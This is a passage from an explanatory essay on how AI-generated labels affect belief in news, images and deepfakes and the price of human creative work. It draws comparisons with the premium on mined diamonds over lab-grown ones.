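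The wider gap has also made fraud more profitable. At a 20% discount, a seller who passed off a lab-grown diamond as a $7,000 mined one would have gained $1,400. At average 2026 retail prices, the gain is $3,869, even though the mined stone is now much cheaper.

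## How labels change belief in media and the price of human work

The words "laboratory-grown" on a diamond report change what buyers will pay for the stone. An AI label on a photograph or an article may do the same, but it can also make people doubt whether the content is true. In experiments, AI labels slightly lower belief in both true and false content, and often lower people's opinion of creative work. There is much less evidence on what people pay for labeled work.

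### Belief in labeled news

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Labeling a ChatGPT headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the second. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabeled as AI-generated. A label reading "False" had roughly three times the effect.

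Readers seem to assume that "AI-generated" means AI did everything. In the second experiment, the label had no detectable effect when participants learned that AI had only improved the style or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings by about the same amount when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article as when they got no explanation. An unexplained label therefore lowers ratings of an article that AI only lightly edited about as much as ratings of one written entirely by AI.

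*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Such a sample is better evidence about the public than the volunteer samples in most such studies. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. Half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but didn't change their support for it.

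Labels also did little to reduce persuasion in an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). The 1,601 American participants each read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. On average, support rose by 9.74 points out of 100. People who saw an AI label and people who saw no label differed by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8, so a label could have removed up to about a fifth of the effect without the experiment detecting it. The label described the author as an expert AI model, which is more flattering than the plain "AI-generated" that most platforms use.

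### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A warning has a stronger impression to counteract when a video shows somebody confessing. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. Viewers who got no warning rated his guilt at 2.14 on a scale from −3 to 3. Those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake rated it at 0.62. A third group, who saw a version with noise covering the confession, rated it at −0.29. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect.

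Across three experiments with 673 people in total, 47 to 56% of warned viewers still judged the person guilty because of the video. The share was about the same among those who said they believed the video was fake. These figures may overstate the problem, because viewers had no other information about the made-up character and may have treated the confession as part of the story. With a real politician, they could have drawn on what they already knew.

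### What people infer from a missing label

If a platform labels some AI images, users may take the unlabeled ones to be real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw twelve posts, six with AI images and six with news photographs, and judged whether the events had happened. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one. The labels lowered belief in those images by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) and raised belief in the unlabeled images by 0.057. It made no difference whether the label read "AI-generated" or "Misleading."

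Most of that small gain seems to have gone to the real photographs, which would be a benefit. The unlabeled AI images gained about half as much, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. In two larger experiments with 11,044 people, described in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, partial labeling also made unlabeled content seem more authentic. The labels lowered belief in posts with AI images even when the claims were true.

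Labeling AI images seems to make an older kind of misinformation, false claims paired with real photographs, more effective. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with AI images or photographs. Labels raised the share of people who correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also more likely to disbelieve true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

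| Experiment | Labeled content | Belief in labeled items | Belief in unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Down 2.4 and 4.2 points | No detectable change |
| Wang and colleagues | A news article | Down 4.1 points | Not tested |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Images in posts | Down 9.1 points | Up 1.9 points |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Images in posts | Down 2.8 points for false claims | Up for false claims with photographs |

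The first three rows convert each result to a scale of 0 to 100, and the last gives the change in the share of people who believed the claim. The headline experiments don't really contradict the others on unlabeled items, because their margin of error includes a gain of up to 2.2 points, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one for images.

These were all single sessions, so they can't show whether people get used to labels. Wang and colleagues found that the label had less effect on people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that familiarity may weaken it. If anything, the image studies suggest that the effect has grown over time. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, measured a loss of 0.14 standard deviations for the label "AI-generated" among Americans in late 2023, half the loss Pawelczyk's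 team found in Germany in April 2025. But the two studies used different pictures in different countries, so time may not explain the difference.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also give people a new way to deny genuine evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend." A politician caught on tape can say AI made the recording, and voters who know this is possible may give the politician the benefit of the doubt.

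*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely denying real scandals, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician involved. Some responses claimed there was so much misinformation that nobody could know what was true. Others accused opponents of fabricating the story and appealed to supporters for loyalty. Both kinds of false denial won more support than silence or an apology.

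The denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Schiff and colleagues also found that the denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, and in one experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

The video result is less settled than the text result. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that appeals to uncertainty gained nothing against video, but they note some signs that accusing opponents worked. Schiff's team also released its results by 2023, before most people had seen realistic AI video. Viewers who now know that a convincing video can be fake may be more willing to accept a denial.

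Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told some viewers that a real video was a deepfake. In one experiment, these viewers were more likely to think it was fake than viewers who got only a general warning about deepfakes, but in another the false warning made no clear difference. Most of the falsely warned viewers still judged the man guilty because of the video, 66% in one experiment and 79% in the other. The general warning didn't convince people that the real video was fake, but it lowered their rating of the man's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49.

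People have already tried such denials in court and in politics. In 2023, a family suing Tesla over a fatal crash wanted to question Elon Musk about his recorded statements about the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk, like many public figures, was a target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to testify. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd at a Detroit airport, although many news organizations had photographed and filmed it. Other evidence was available in both cases, but a witness with the only recording of an event is in a weaker position unless the camera signed it.

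### Ratings of identical work

Researchers test whether people value human work for its own sake by showing everyone the same work and changing only the stated author. In an experiment summarized in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 565 people liked identical paintings less and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful when they believed AI had made them.

The penalty for AI labels isn't universal. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes an experiment in which listeners liked classical excerpts less if they thought AI had composed them, but this belief had no consistent effect on how much they liked electronic music. Listeners may already expect machines to play a part in electronic music.

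For fiction, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant penalty for an AI label among 254 people who each read one of two short stories. Across both stories, the average score was 4.51 with an AI label, 4.72 with a human label and 4.37 with no label. But with about 80 readers per group, the true penalty relative to a human label could be as large as 0.65 points, or zero.

Researchers also disagree about whether people mark AI work down or human work up. In a study of short online content, *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that an AI label lowered perceived value, but a "human-made" label added nothing compared with no label, apparently because people assumed that a person had made the unlabeled items. *Struggle Premium* (2026) cites research on art that found a bonus for human work rather than a penalty for AI work. A certificate of human authorship is worth little if buyers already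 assume that a person made the work.

Outside experiments, people's assumptions about who made a work may favor human artists. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whoever had made them. The study can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a person had made it, or the reverse.

### From ratings to payment

In *Struggle Premium*, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They did not have to pay anything when they answered, and people often spend differently from how they say they will.

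The economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson tested whether labeling a story as AI-written lowers what readers will pay for it. They paid people to read the first half of a story written by ChatGPT, told some of them that a human had written it, and then asked how much of their payment they would give up to read the ending. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it lower, but they were willing to give up about as much. The study used only one story, but it suggests that a lower rating does not necessarily mean readers will pay less.

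At 2026 retail prices, buyers who choose a one-carat mined diamond over a lab-grown one pay almost $3,900 extra for its origin. No experiment on AI-generated media has involved a sum close to that.

### Music, pictures and writing on the market

Human work can sell at a large premium over AI work even as its own price falls. Suppose an illustration cost $200 before image generators existed, and now an AI image costs $5 and a similar human one costs $120. Buyers pay $115 extra for the human work, but the illustrator earns 40% less per picture than before. Mined diamonds followed this pattern. Their price fell by half while their premium over lab-grown stones widened.

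The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance site Upwork after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month. Those figures cover only the first months after the release, when the models were much weaker than they are now. The study didn't test whether clients would have paid more for a guarantee that no AI was involved.

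Stock-image companies initially chose different policies. Getty Images banned AI-generated uploads in 2022, while Adobe Stock accepted them if contributors labeled them. A company that needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure has little reason to care who made it, so a ban may appeal to customers mainly as protection against legal trouble over copyright.

Music streaming subscribers don't pay by the track, but a service can change how easily they find AI music. The French service Deezer runs its own detector, and by October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer planned to let users remove such tracks from their searches by the end of the year.

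In July 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of Deezer's daily uploads for the first time, but Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer*, reports that they had little effect on listening. Plays matter more than uploads to musicians' income. If a service divides a fixed pool of money according to plays and AI tracks get 1% of them, other musicians lose 1% of the pool, however many AI tracks there are. But the low number of plays doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music, because Deezer doesn't recommend it to them.

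Many listeners don't seem to notice AI music in their own playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries wanted labels on AI music, and that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. It also cites Deezer's internal data, which show that 57% do have such tracks. If both figures describe the same people, at least 31% of them have AI-generated tracks without knowing it.

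### Why sellers keep quiet

Sellers of mined diamonds want buyers to know the stones' origin because it raises the price. Sellers of AI-generated work are tempted to hide its origin, as diamond growers would be if no laboratory could reliably identify their stones. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) reports an experiment with 817 Americans in which AI-generated headshots got higher quality ratings than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosing the use of AI lowered the ratings. A photographer who used AI without disclosing it would get the higher ratings and avoid the penalty.

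The calculation is the same as for a false certificate. Suppose an illustrator can charge $200 for a picture, but only $150 after admitting that AI made it. If the client has a 2% chance of finding out, the illustrator earns more on average by staying silent, unless discovery would cost more than $2,500.

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists several influences on writers, including the chance of detection, the penalty for a false claim, and how often other people disclose. When few people disclose, a writer may conclude that disclosure is unnecessary, and one who does disclose stands out. This helps explain why so few American newspapers disclosed their use of AI. Deezer avoids this problem by applying the label itself, but its approach requires a detector that works.

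Failing to disclose AI use also harms people who don't use AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Readers trusted a profile less when told that AI wrote it, but only if they believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Buyers who know that a market is mixed have reason to suspect every seller, including those who don't use AI.

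That suspicion could eventually make a certificate of human authorship worth having. Mined diamonds needed no proof of origin until buyers learned that lab-grown ones were on sale. Suppose readers would pay $5 more for a book by a person than for one by AI. If they think 95% of uncertified books are by people, a trusted certificate adds only 25 cents to what they will pay. If they think half are, it adds $2.50.

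### Buyers who want origin and buyers who don't

A couple who choose a mined diamond over an identical-looking lab-grown one are paying for its origin. Someone who receives a handwritten letter may likewise value it because the sender spent an hour on it, and be disappointed by a better-worded letter from a chatbot. Human work of this kind could keep a separate price, as mined diamonds have, if buyers can trust that a person made it.

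Much writing and illustration has no such buyers. People read a washing machine's manual to get the machine working, and they would prefer a clear one written by AI to a confusing one written by a person. Even a perfectly accurate label won't protect the price of human work here. The same person may pay to hear a singer in concert but not care who composed the music in a shop.

News readers mainly need to know whether a claim is true. An AI-generated chart can be accurate, and a real photograph of an old flood can accompany a false report of a new one. Labeling AI content would lower belief in the chart and might raise belief in the report, which would have no label. Altay and Gilardi therefore recommend labeling false AI content as false, not just as AI-generated.

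Evidence is a partial exception, because a picture proves little about an event unless it came from a camera. An insurer looking at a photograph of a dented car needs to know that the photograph is real, but also that it shows the customer's car and that the dent is new.
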